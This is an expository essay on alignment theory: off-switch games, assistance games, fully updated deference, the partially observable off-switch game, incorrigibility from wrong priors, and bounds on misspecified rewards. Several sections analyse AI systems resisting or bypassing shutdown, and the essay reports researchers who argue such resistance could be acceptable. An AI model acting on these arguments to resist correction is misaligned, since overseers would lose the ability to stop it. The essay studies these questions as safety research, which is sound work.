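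E[max(U, 0)]

Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is at least as good as acting at once or switching off. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative. The gain over acting at once is the average loss that she prevents. The robot defers because her decision carries information about U, even though its goal includes nothing about obedience or off switches. If her choice were unrelated to U, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off.

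The result holds however confident the robot is, but the size of the gain varies widely. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1. With a standard deviation of 2, waiting is worth about 1.40, which is 0.40 more than acting. With a standard deviation of 0.5, U is negative only about 2% of the time, and waiting is worth 0.004 more than acting.

Unlike in the game, waiting usually has some downside in real life. If waiting reduced utility by 0.01, the first robot would still defer, but the second would act without asking. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a hypothetical household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. This robot would be safe but practically useless. The best policy will usually skip some of those questions, so the human won't always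 have a chance to object before the robot acts, though it may still stop if she tells it to.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assigns separate penalties to the system asking the human and to her stepping in. If the system asks and she trusts it, both incur the penalty for asking. If she steps in, they gain the value of her correction minus both penalties. In this game, the system has another reason to ask sparingly, because she doesn't see everything it sees. If it asks only in the situation where its action might do harm, she can infer from the question that this situation has arisen. If it asks in every situation, she learns nothing from being asked and has to give one answer for all of them.

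Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies can make it defer more, but it can also make the robot less useful. In the kitchen, a robot that should be 95% sure of Goal 1 but is built to be only 50% sure will ask every time, and lose 0.45 on average by doing so. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty, and extra deference reduced value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

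### Humans who make mistakes

Their example of a human who shouldn't have an off switch is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, because it's clear what the car should do and the toddler's judgement is poor.

For a robot with a normal belief, they derive a formula for how much better waiting is than the best alternative:

gain = σ² × (average slope of the human's response) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot)

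Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the robot's belief. The slope measures how much more likely she is to approve the action when it is slightly better for her. The first term is the value her interventions add by tracking her interests, and the second is the loss they would cause if they were random. With μ = 1, σ = 2 and a perfectly rational human, the formula gives 4 × 0.176 − 1 × 0.309, or about 0.40 as before. If she approves bad actions more often than good ones, the slope is negative on average and the robot should never wait.

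Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the bell curve and allow any belief and any pattern of human error. With only two buttons to choose from, every kind of irrationality comes down to some chance of pressing the wrong one. The robot then needs five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. Waiting is worth

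P(good) × P(she approves it) × average gain − P(bad) × P(she approves it) × average loss

so waiting beats acting when the harm she can be expected to stop exceeds the benefit she can be expected to block by mistake. For the bell curves above, if she errs equally often about good and bad actions, the limits are as follows.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief (mean 1) | Gain from waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which the robot should act |
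|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 22% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly use a model in which people err mainly when little is at stake, which supports deference more than a constant error rate does. Under either assumption, a robot that is nearly sure of its goal will tolerate almost no human error.

Robots tend to become more certain about what people want as they learn. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives a long series of orders from a human who sometimes gives the wrong one. The robot treats each order as evidence about her goal and then does what seems best. The paper proves that the best such robot obeys every order only if the human never errs. Otherwise it starts to disobey as it learns, and in the long run it follows only the orders that were best for her. It also serves her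 goal better than a robot that always obeys. This advantage is eventually larger if she makes more mistakes, but it takes longer to appear because her orders are poorer evidence. On these assumptions, a robot that is learning correctly becomes less obedient over time. However, a robot with a wrong model of the human would also obey less and less, with equal confidence.

### When the system knows things that the human does not

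In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) shows that the robot might not defer even to a perfectly rational human if each knows something the other doesn't.

In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. An AI assistant writes code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0.

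| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 she should refuse, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative, and on version 2.0 she should agree. This policy yields 1 on average. Under the best policy, the assistant runs legacy code without asking, since that loses at most 1, and asks only about modern code. She gives the same answers as before, and the average rises to 7/4.

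Both players want the same thing here, and the human is better off when the assistant sometimes bypasses her. The assistant could remove the need for this by telling her which code it has written. She could then make every decision correctly, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general when the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, and also when it knows nothing relevant that she doesn't.

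Partial measures can make things worse. A second version of the example has three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

When the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to ask about both types of code. When she can see the full number, it does best to run code A without asking and ask only about code B. She then knows that any question is about code B, so she can approve it on version 1.1 and refuse it on version 1.0. The average rises from 1 to 4/3, and the assistant defers half as often. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which the assistant defers less after it loses information or gains a limited ability to send messages. They don't know how common such cases are outside constructed examples.

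Less deference isn't a loss if the shared payoff captures everything the human cares about. But the payoff may be only the best approximation of her preferences that someone could write down, and then the off switch protects whatever the payoff leaves out.

### Keeping options open

The chance to learn what people want can change a system's policy even when the system can't ask and has to wait to be told. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies this case as a "delayed specification game". The system starts with a probability distribution over goals and learns nothing more until the human reveals the true goal at a random time. From then on, it follows the best policy for that goal. What it should do before then depends on how soon it expects to learn the goal.

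Let q be the chance at each step that the human reveals the goal. Turner and colleagues prove that, until she does, the system should act as though the reward for being in a state s were

(1 − q) × (mean reward of s) + q × (average, over the candidate goals, of the best total achievable from s)

with a discount factor of (1 − q)γ instead of γ. The first part is the familiar mean reward. The second measures how well placed the system would be if it learned the true goal right now. Because the human's announcement is built into this formula, a designer can find the best policy by solving an ordinary planning problem with a single reward function, which is far easier than planning over every possible future belief.

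For example, suppose that a robot can fit out a new kitchen once, for either baking or grilling. The right choice earns 2 a day, while the wrong one or an empty kitchen earns nothing. Both goals are equally likely, and γ is 0.9. A fitted kitchen therefore earns 1 a day on average, for an expected discounted total of 10. If the robot knew the goal and the kitchen was still empty, it could start earning 2 a day tomorrow, for a discounted total of 18. The formula gives (1 − q) × 1 + q × 10 = 1 + 9q for the fitted kitchen and 18q for the empty one. So the robot should leave the kitchen empty if q is above 1/9, which means it expects to learn the goal within nine days on average. If q is below 1/9, it should pick a kitchen and start cooking. At q = 0, only the mean reward remains in the formula.

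Turner and colleagues wanted a principled account of side effects, such as furniture that a robot breaks because it is rewarded only for crossing the room. They tested an existing method that penalises a system for changing how well it could pursue a set of randomly chosen goals. In two small grid worlds, they revealed a new goal to the penalised system at step 10 of 20 and compared its score with that of a system trained only on the original reward. In the first world, where the risk was getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner, the penalised system did better for 780 of 1,000 random goals. In the second, where the risk was bumping into a pedestrian, it did better for only 493, about half, although its average score was slightly higher. Turner and colleagues are unsure why the second result differs.

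A crucial assumption is that the system's actions don't affect when the announcement comes. If they did, the system's best way to keep its options open might be to stay out of the human's reach. Turner and colleagues warn that a system that preserves its own options may also stop people from correcting it.

### Does the difference last?

The off-switch game has only one round and one source of information, the human's decision whether to switch the robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the lack of another source as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a human whose interventions are good evidence about the goal.

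Extra rounds can give the robot a reason to ignore an order to shut off, even without another source of information. Freedman and Gleave imagine a game of 100 rounds in which the robot has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly concludes that this action is bad for her, but the other may be good and there are 99 rounds left, so it does better to stay on, do nothing this round and propose the second action next. Letting the human also answer "wait" fixes this, because she can then reject one proposal without rejecting all the others. An order to shut off then means that nothing the robot might propose is worth having. Freedman and Gleave also find some comfort in how their robots behaved when they ignored the order, because they typically paused or asked again and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had just rejected.

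A more fundamental objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, starts with a system that considers three utility functions equally likely to be the true one: U₁, U₂ and U₃. No single outcome is good under all three. The system begins to pursue U₁ and sees its programmers reaching for the off switch. It concludes that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ at 50% each. It also believes that the programmers, left to themselves, would do fairly well by whichever of the two is right. With invented numbers, its options might look like this:

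| Policy | If U₂ is right | If U₃ is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Pursue U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Pursue a mixture of the two | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shut down and leave it to the humans | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which is right, then pursue it | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Without the last row, the system shuts down even though it thinks people are much less capable than it is, because it has to guess which goal is right and they don't. This is the hopeful argument for uncertainty, and it depends on the numbers. If a half-and-half mixture of the goals were worth 80 under both, the system would pursue the mixture instead. With the last row included, this argument no longer applies, because the system doesn't have to guess. The chance to learn gives it a reason to want the information, but letting people stay in charge is only one way to get it.

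A system that can foresee the last row has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still learning. Once it has nothing left to learn, the mean-reward result applies again. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent system will be as correctable as if it had started with the utility function it will end up with.

Arbital argues that making the system believe it can't find out which goal is right would also undermine the case for deference. The system shuts down only because it expects people to act differently depending on which goal is right, and if they do, it can learn the answer by watching them. The same difficulty applies to the learning procedure, because a system that expects its procedure to lead to some final goal has a reason to stop people from replacing that procedure with one that leads to a different goal.

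*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the problem with a system that aims to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to shut it down, arguing that it should let them take over because they know the colour and it isn't sure. The system asks them for the colour, learns that it is red, and goes ahead with making red paperclips.

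### Is a system that resists shutdown making a mistake?

The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov replies that the system in Arbital's example might be right when it refuses to shut down because it expects to serve the true goal better than people would. If one of its three candidates for that goal is what people want, shutting it down would lose them 35 points in the invented example, so the refusal serves them. If none of the three is, the system's prior gave the true goal a probability of zero, and the fault lies in the prior. Vendrov grants that it may be very hard to build a system with a good prior, and to keep its beliefs accurate under competitive pressure to build systems that simply get things done. But in Vendrov's view these are separate problems, and the argument about deference adds little to them.

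Rohin Shah similarly thinks that if someone could remove the practical obstacles to specifying such a distribution over goals, it would be fine for a system to maximise expected utility under it, even though the system would then prevent people from shutting it down. The system would be aligned (it would do what people want) but not corrigible (it wouldn't let them correct it).

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepts much of this but argues that it doesn't settle the matter. Once a system has seen all the evidence, uncertainty no longer keeps it correctable, so somebody must still write down a learning procedure that gives the right answer given unlimited data. Many researchers think this is the hardest part of the problem. They became interested in corrigibility because they hoped it would let them avoid solving that part, and the argument about deference shows that uncertainty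 about the goal won't. Christiano allows that a system may be a long way from having seen all the evidence, and it could be useful for a long time while it is still learning. According to Christiano, Russell thinks that cognitive science might keep improving the models of human behaviour as AI advances.

Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about the same point in replies published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. Russell objected that a system can become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers began with a prior that excluded everything else, such as a prior that people want paperclips, with only the colour in doubt. Yudkowsky answered that the system doesn't need to become certain, because it stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile. He expects that for any learning rule anyone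 now knows how to state, the average goal at that point will be far from human values. He also argued that even a perfect rule would produce a system that does the right thing but still can't be corrected.

Russell also pointed out that "stay on and keep observing" is itself an action. In the off-switch game, the robot should announce any action whose value to the human is in doubt, and let her veto it. Arbital's example supports this reply. Leaving the system on is supposed to be worth 95 to people and switching it off only 60, so if they press the switch, either they or the system is making a mistake. A system with a wide enough range of candidate goals, and some respect for human judgement, would take the order as evidence that its plan to keep learning and then act was bad for them. A system that considers only U₁, U₂ and U₃ cannot draw that conclusion, because the plan does well under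 all three, so it has to attribute the order to human error.

The dispute therefore depends on the system's prior and its model of human behaviour. If they are good, a system that stops deferring has usually learned enough to be trusted, as Milli and colleagues found. But if they are bad in a way that evidence can't correct, the chance to learn doesn't protect people in the cases where they will want to use the off switch.

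### Off switches and wrong priors

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a small programming error can break the link between uncertainty and deference. ("CIRL" stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games.) In one example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the system believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

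The faulty system is as uncertain about θ as the working one, but it now rates the risky action above the safe one whatever θ is. The value of information is therefore zero, so the system has no reason to heed anything the human tells it, including an order to shut down. In 5% of cases the system is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. She gains at most 2 in the other 95%. Her average payoff is therefore at most 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6, whatever orders she gives.

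Carey then adds a rule that forces the system to shut down on command, whatever it believes. Now the human can order the safe action first and shut the system down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if the system can find a route around the point where the switch works, a faulty system takes it, and the loss returns. A large reward for shutting down makes even the working system shut down. A reward exactly equal to what it would have received by carrying on leaves it indifferent, so small differences decide what it does. It accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse off, but not if the parts of the switch have some small use elsewhere.

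A sign error is an extreme case, but Carey notes that a wrong prior can have the same effect, and Milli and colleagues found a milder version in their simulations. A robot whose model left out some of what the human cared about obeyed less than it should have. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more, and still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend erring towards a model that is too rich. They also suggest that the robot obey for a while at first, test how well its model predicts the human's orders, and keep obeying if the predictions are poor. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and gives both the same name. It predicts every order perfectly, passes the test, and then carries out the bad action every time. If it can't recognise the action of shutting down, it will always ignore the off switch.

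Carey instead wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong and that the system has no reason to remove. Later work pursues the same aim without relying on uncertainty about preferences. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function can make a system meet a standard list of corrigibility requirements in every environment where it can switch itself off or rewrite its own rewards. Nayebi proposes separate reward functions in a strict order of priority, so that the system uses the one for its task only after those for safety. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also leaves preferences aside and deals with when a system should call on a human whose attention is limited. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*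 (2025) keeps the assistance game but treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task.

Alex Turner, whose work on delayed specification relies on an assistance game, raised a broader worry in a review of Russell's *Human Compatible*. An uncertainty-based system needs a prior that includes the true goal, a model of the mistakes people make, an account of what they believe, and a way to pick out the right person in a world model it constantly revises. Turner doubts that designers can get all of these right enough at once, and expects small errors in some of them to do great harm. Turner considers it more robust for a system to estimate how highly a particular person would rate each possible action after long reflection, and take the action with the highest estimate. Turner thinks errors in these estimates would almost certainly not turn the system against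 the person. That seems too optimistic, because a system that always picks the highest estimate will tend to pick actions it has overrated, which is the winner's curse again. But the system has no long-term plan that a shutdown would interrupt, so it has less reason to resist being shut down.

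## Is a nearly correct goal as good as a goal that is probably correct?

In Carey's example, the system's goal is exactly right in 90% of cases and disastrous in the rest. A designer could instead write a goal that is always slightly wrong. These two goals can lead to very different losses, and usually only the one that might be disastrous gives the system a reason to be careful.

Let r be the true goal and r̂ the reward function that the system has. If r̂ is an approximate specification, then

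|r̂(o) − r(o)| ≤ ε for every outcome o

If r̂ is a high-probability specification, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and otherwise r̂ may be wrong by any amount. The probability measures the designer's uncertainty about whether they wrote the right function. A wrong function stays wrong however many times the system acts.

### Errors that are small everywhere

Suppose the system takes the action â that scores highest under r̂, while a* is the best action under r. Then

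r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − ε ≥ r̂(a*) − ε ≥ r(a*) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle one holds because â has the highest score under r̂. The regret is therefore at most 2ε. In the risotto example, every score on the robot's list is within 0.5 of the human's own score, so she loses at most 1 point. If the list gives 8 to a rich risotto that she would score 7.5, and 7.9 to a light one that she would score 8.4, the robot serves the rich one and she loses 0.9 points, nearly the maximum. The bound also holds when outcomes are uncertain, because an average of errors that are each at most ε is at most ε.

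When the system acts over many steps, the errors can add up to ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ), so every policy's value under r̂ is within ε/(1 − γ) of its value under r. The same three-step argument, applied to whole policies instead of single actions, shows that the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 10.

The total at stake grows by the same factor, so this is less serious than it sounds. If each of ten rewards lies between 0 and 10, their total lies between 0 and 100, and a regret of 10 is a tenth of that range, just as a regret of 1 is a tenth of the range for a single choice. How much the error matters depends on how large ε is compared with the differences between the policies the system can choose from.

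In Van Roy's three-state world, a nearly correct goal is not as good as one that is probably correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small mistaken reward for the intermediate state can keep the system there. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the wait is 1,000 steps, and the designer scores the intermediate state 5 instead of −1. The largest error is 6, so the regret is at most twice that, or 12 per step. But the best policy earns only about 0.1 per step and the worst earns −1, so this limit doesn't rule out even the worst policy, which is the one the system picks.

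A system given only ε, the bound on its errors, has little reason to act differently. An action's true score could be as low as r̂ − ε, but subtracting ε from every score leaves the actions in the same order. Asking the human is also of little value, since her answer can improve the result by at most 2ε, the most the system can lose without asking.

### A small chance of a large error

Now let Δ be the most that the system can lose in a single choice if its goal is badly wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ it loses at most 2ε, and otherwise it loses at most Δ, so as long as Δ is at least 2ε,

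expected loss ≤ (1 − δ)2ε + δΔ

In the earlier kitchen example, Δ could be 18, the gap between the new recipe's best score of 10 and its worst of −8. A robot that might poison somebody has a much larger Δ, say 10,000. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the limits on the expected loss are as follows.

| What the designer knows about the goal | Δ = 18 | Δ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every score is within 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
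| Every score is exactly right with probability 0.99 | 0.18 | 100 |
| Every score is within 0.5 with probability 0.99 | 1.17 | 101 |

A probably correct goal is better than a nearly correct one when mistakes do little harm, and far worse when they do great harm. The limits for a goal that is certain to be within 0.5 and one that is 99% sure to be exact are equal at Δ = 100. To keep the contribution of δ at 0.18 when Δ is 10,000, the designer would have to be wrong less than once in 55,000 tries, and it is hard to imagine what evidence about human values could justify that much confidence.

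A small chance of a large error can also change the best policy if the error would affect some actions more than others. Suppose the robot's list gives the new recipe 10 and the usual one 3. The score for the usual recipe is certain, but there is a 1% chance that the new recipe is really worth −L. On average, the new recipe is worth 9.9 − 0.01L, so a robot that cannot ask should switch to the usual recipe once L exceeds 690. If the robot can ask, and loses 1 point by doing so, it should ask once L exceeds 97, because there is a 0.01 probability that the answer prevents the mistake and saves L + 3 points. A robot that is 99% sure should then ask every time, whereas a robot whose scores are all within 0.5 of the true values should never give up more than 1 point to ask.

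### Probably approximately aligned policies

Berdoz and Wattenhofer, whose ε and δ apply to a policy's welfare instead of a goal's scores, prove that probably approximately aligned policies exist by constructing one. Their planner needs a world model, which predicts how society will respond to each action, and a random sample of citizens, called assessors, who report how satisfied they would be in a given state of society. To choose between two tax rates, it does the following:

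1. For each rate, it uses the world model to generate many possible next states of society.
2. It asks the assessors to score each state, combines their scores into one welfare figure, and averages the figures.
3. It repeats this from the generated states for a fixed number of steps ahead, assuming that it will always take the action that looks best, and adds the discounted later welfare.
4. It chooses the rate with the higher total.

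The number of states the planner simulates doesn't depend on the number of possible states of society, which may be infinite. But it grows exponentially with the number of steps the planner looks ahead.

The guarantee requires a very accurate world model. For every state and action, the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the predicted ones must be below

ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8 × (range of utilities)²)

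If γ = 0.9, utilities span a range of 1, and ε = 1 (a tenth of the range of total welfare), the limit is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. For an event with a true probability of 50%, the model's estimate must then be within about 0.025 percentage points. No economic model predicts the effects of a tax change that well. If γ is 0.99 and ε is still a tenth of the range, the limit is 10,000 times lower. The computation is just as unrealistic, because with γ = 0.9 and a perfect world model, Berdoz and Wattenhofer's formulas still require the planner to look at least 64 steps ahead and simulate hundreds of millions of states for each action it considers. They themselves think it unlikely that such policies could be a primary tool for social decisions.

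Berdoz and Wattenhofer's δ covers the chance that the sampled assessors are unrepresentative or the simulated futures unusual, but not the possibility that the assessors' reports are a poor guide to what is good for people. They assume that each person's utilities stay constant over time and that people can evaluate an entire state of society. A larger sample makes δ smaller but doesn't correct a mistake that all the assessors share, so a policy can be probably approximately aligned, with a tiny δ, and still serve the wrong goal.

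Sampling can also fail because of how a society defines welfare. If welfare is the satisfaction of the worst-off person, the sample has to include that person. If only one person is worst off, a sample of 1,000 assessors from a population of a million misses that person 99.9% of the time. The existence theorem therefore excludes this definition.

One lemma in the proof closely resembles the formula for expected loss above. Suppose that each of a planner's estimates of an action's long-run value is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. Its policy then falls short of the best one by at most

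(2ε + 2δ × (range of long-run values)) / (1 − γ)

There are two differences. The ε here is an error in long-run values, which already include the accumulated errors in the rewards. The term with δ is also divided by 1 − γ, because a planner that draws new samples for every decision can draw unrepresentative samples at any of them.

#### Policies that avoid ruin

Because this standard is demanding, Berdoz and Wattenhofer also define a weaker one. A policy is "safe" if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action it might take leads on average to a situation from which the best policy could still achieve a welfare of at least ω. The safe policy doesn't have to achieve ω itself.

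Any existing system, including one whose workings nobody understands, can become safe in this sense if a filter blocks some of its actions. The filter uses the planner to estimate each action's long-run value and allows the action only if the estimate is at least

γω + (highest utility) + (margin for errors)

The immediate benefit of an action can't exceed the highest utility, so the rest of a passing action's value must come from the future it leaves open. With γ = 0.9, utilities between 0 and 1 and ω = 5, an action needs an estimate of 5.5 plus the margin, and the highest possible value is 10. The margin grows as the world model becomes less accurate. At a divergence of about 0.001, only an action with an estimate of 10 could pass, even with no sampling error. That divergence is roughly 8,000 times the limit for near-optimal policies, but the filter already blocks almost everything at much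 smaller divergences. The filter also measures ruin by the same reported utilities, so it doesn't count the loss of something that the assessors fail to value.

### Agreement within ε

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) instead uses ε and δ to describe how closely people and machines agree. In its model, N agents, some human and some artificial, start with different information and different priors. They exchange messages about M objectives, each of which scores the possible states of the world from 0 to 1. They agree on an objective when any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

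Agents can agree in this sense and all be wrong. For example, a person and a machine agree perfectly if both expect a drug to score 0.9, even if its true score is 0.2. Nayebi's results describe how much communication agents need to reach agreement, but not whether the agreed goal is close to the true one.

For some sets of objectives and priors, any method requires at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

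bits of communication. Greater precision is cheap by this formula, since halving ε adds only about one bit per objective for each pair of agents. More objectives and more agents are what make agreement expensive. Nayebi also gives a procedure that always succeeds, after a number of messages on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

where D is the number of possible states. Here ε and δ have the same effect, and halving either one quadruples the second term.

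Both formulas assume agents with unlimited computing power. For realistic agents, Nayebi's guarantee can require an impractical amount of computation. Two agents who share a prior and have one objective, with ε and δ both at one half, might need more steps than there are atoms in the universe if their conversation must also look to an observer much like one between ideal reasoners. That is an upper limit for one procedure, and a better one might need far fewer steps. But for procedures that learn about other agents' beliefs by random sampling, Nayebi proves that exponential growth in the number of steps is sometimes unavoidable, because the agents may disagree only about a state so rare that almost no sample contains it.

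Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that reward hacking, in which a system scores well by unintended means, is "globally inevitable" in large worlds. Both conclusions go somewhat beyond the theorems. The minimum amount of communication grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, so it is impractical only if that number is enormous. The proof about rare states depends on specially constructed priors. Still, Nayebi is right to advise designers to test the situations where a mistake would be dangerous instead of spreading their tests evenly.

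### Errors that are small on average

A designer who checks a goal against human judgements usually learns its average error over the tested cases, which is much less useful than its largest error. By the argument for the 2ε bound, the system's loss is at most the error at the action it takes plus the error at the best action, and errors elsewhere don't matter. If a million options have an average error of 0.001, a single option with an error of 1,000 could account for all of it. If that error makes the option look good, the system will choose it.

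*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a model where designers deploy a system once its goal agrees with human values on all but a small share of possible states. One example is a system that controls two railway switches while two trains approach a junction.

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the system |
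|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system's goal is exactly right for three of the four settings, yet the system crashes the trains. Twenty switches would have more than a million settings, and a goal that misjudged only the worst setting would pass almost any test based on random samples. A guarantee that every score is within ε would rule out this goal, because its error for the crash is 1.

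Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, and don't value all states equally, a goal can always lead to the worst possible result by misjudging just one state. If some states are perfect, the goal has to misjudge all of them and one terrible state, since no score can be higher than 1. So people who would be completely happy with many different outcomes are easier to serve. The theorem shows that a catastrophic goal can pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one.

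#### Rare, very large errors

To find out when very large errors matter, El-Mhamdi and Hoang model a measure as the true goal plus an independent error, then consider selecting only the options that score highest on the measure. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves, stricter selection keeps finding better options, although the improvement slows down. When the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, in which very large values are far more common than under a bell curve, stricter selection finds worse options beyond a certain point, because the highest scores are mostly due to large errors.

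Suppose the correlation between the measure and the goal is 0.99, which most people would consider excellent. With bell curves, according to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formula, the measure remains useful until selection is as strict as picking about the best option in 50 billion. With a power law, their rule of thumb is to select no more strictly than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of about 0.99995. They also construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same spread whatever the true value is, yet stricter and stricter selection makes the true result worse without limit. In this case, the largest errors occur among the worst options.

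### Goals that leave something out

A common cause of very large errors is a goal that omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value, where limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. A robot's goal includes only some of these attributes. The paper proves that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the goal has fallen to its lowest possible level. If one hadn't, the robot could have lowered it a little more and used the resources to raise an attribute included in the goal.

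One of their examples is a website that recommends content. People care about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the goal because these are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 5, and no attribute can fall below 0.

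| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Resources used up | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Goal fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The incomplete goal works well at first because there are unused resources. Once these run out, the system can improve its score only by taking resources away from diversity and well-being.

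Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that an incomplete goal can do unlimited harm under a certain condition. Roughly, the condition is that if one attribute gets worse without limit, no improvement in the others can keep people equally well off. Optimising any incomplete goal then eventually pushes people's utility below any given level, provided that an attribute missing from the goal can fall far enough.

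In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth raises two objections to this condition. First, the missing attribute may not be able to fall far enough, so people can end up better off than they started, as in the table. Second, the condition fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though an incomplete goal can still do harm in such a world. Neth instead proposes a test called Actual Balance, which is met if some missing attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. When the test is met, optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than if the system had done nothing.

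On the website, Actual Balance fails at the start, where the sum is 12, because a site with no diversity could still reach 17.3. It holds once all four attributes are at 5, because their sum of 20 exceeds 17.3. Because optimisation drives attributes missing from the goal to their minimum, the condition comes close to assuming its conclusion. It is still useful because it replaces a condition on the shape of a utility function with a question designers might be able to answer, namely whether the goal leaves out anything that people couldn't bear to lose. Neither theorem shows how quickly the harm occurs.

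Listing every attribute doesn't solve the problem. Neth notes that a goal may include every attribute and still weight them wrongly, and Cross and colleagues have since found conditions under which such a goal can be catastrophic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose updating the goal as the world changes, so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most and least while the rest stay fixed. Neth replies that this requires people to measure every attribute and its importance, and that people who could do so wouldn't need an incomplete goal.

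### Using an error bound to choose the policy

Knowing that every score is within ε of its true value doesn't change the best policy, because the possible error is the same for every action. In practice, errors usually grow as a system moves away from familiar behaviour. A designer who knows something about how they grow can choose a more cautious policy than the highest-scoring one.

#### Stopping early

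*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives such a policy from a bound on the angle between two reward functions. As in Ramachandran and Amir's proof, each policy corresponds to a list of weights, so a reward function works like a direction and ranks policies higher the further they lie along it. The paper measures the angle after removing the parts of each reward function that can't affect how it ranks policies. At 0°, the two reward functions rank all policies alike, and at 180° they rank them in opposite order.

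Suppose that the true goal lies at most θ away from the system's goal. During training, each change to the policy is a step at some angle φ from the direction of the system's goal. The angle between the step and the true goal is then at most φ + θ, and the step is sure to help as long as this is below 90°. The system doesn't need to know the true goal to check this. It can stop training when

(increase in its own reward) / (length of the step) < sin θ × (size of its reward function)

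With θ = 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops when a step yields less than half as much as a step straight towards the system's goal. A step at 50° from the system's goal is safe because the true goal is at most 80° away from the step, but a step at 70° could make things worse because the true goal could be 100° away.

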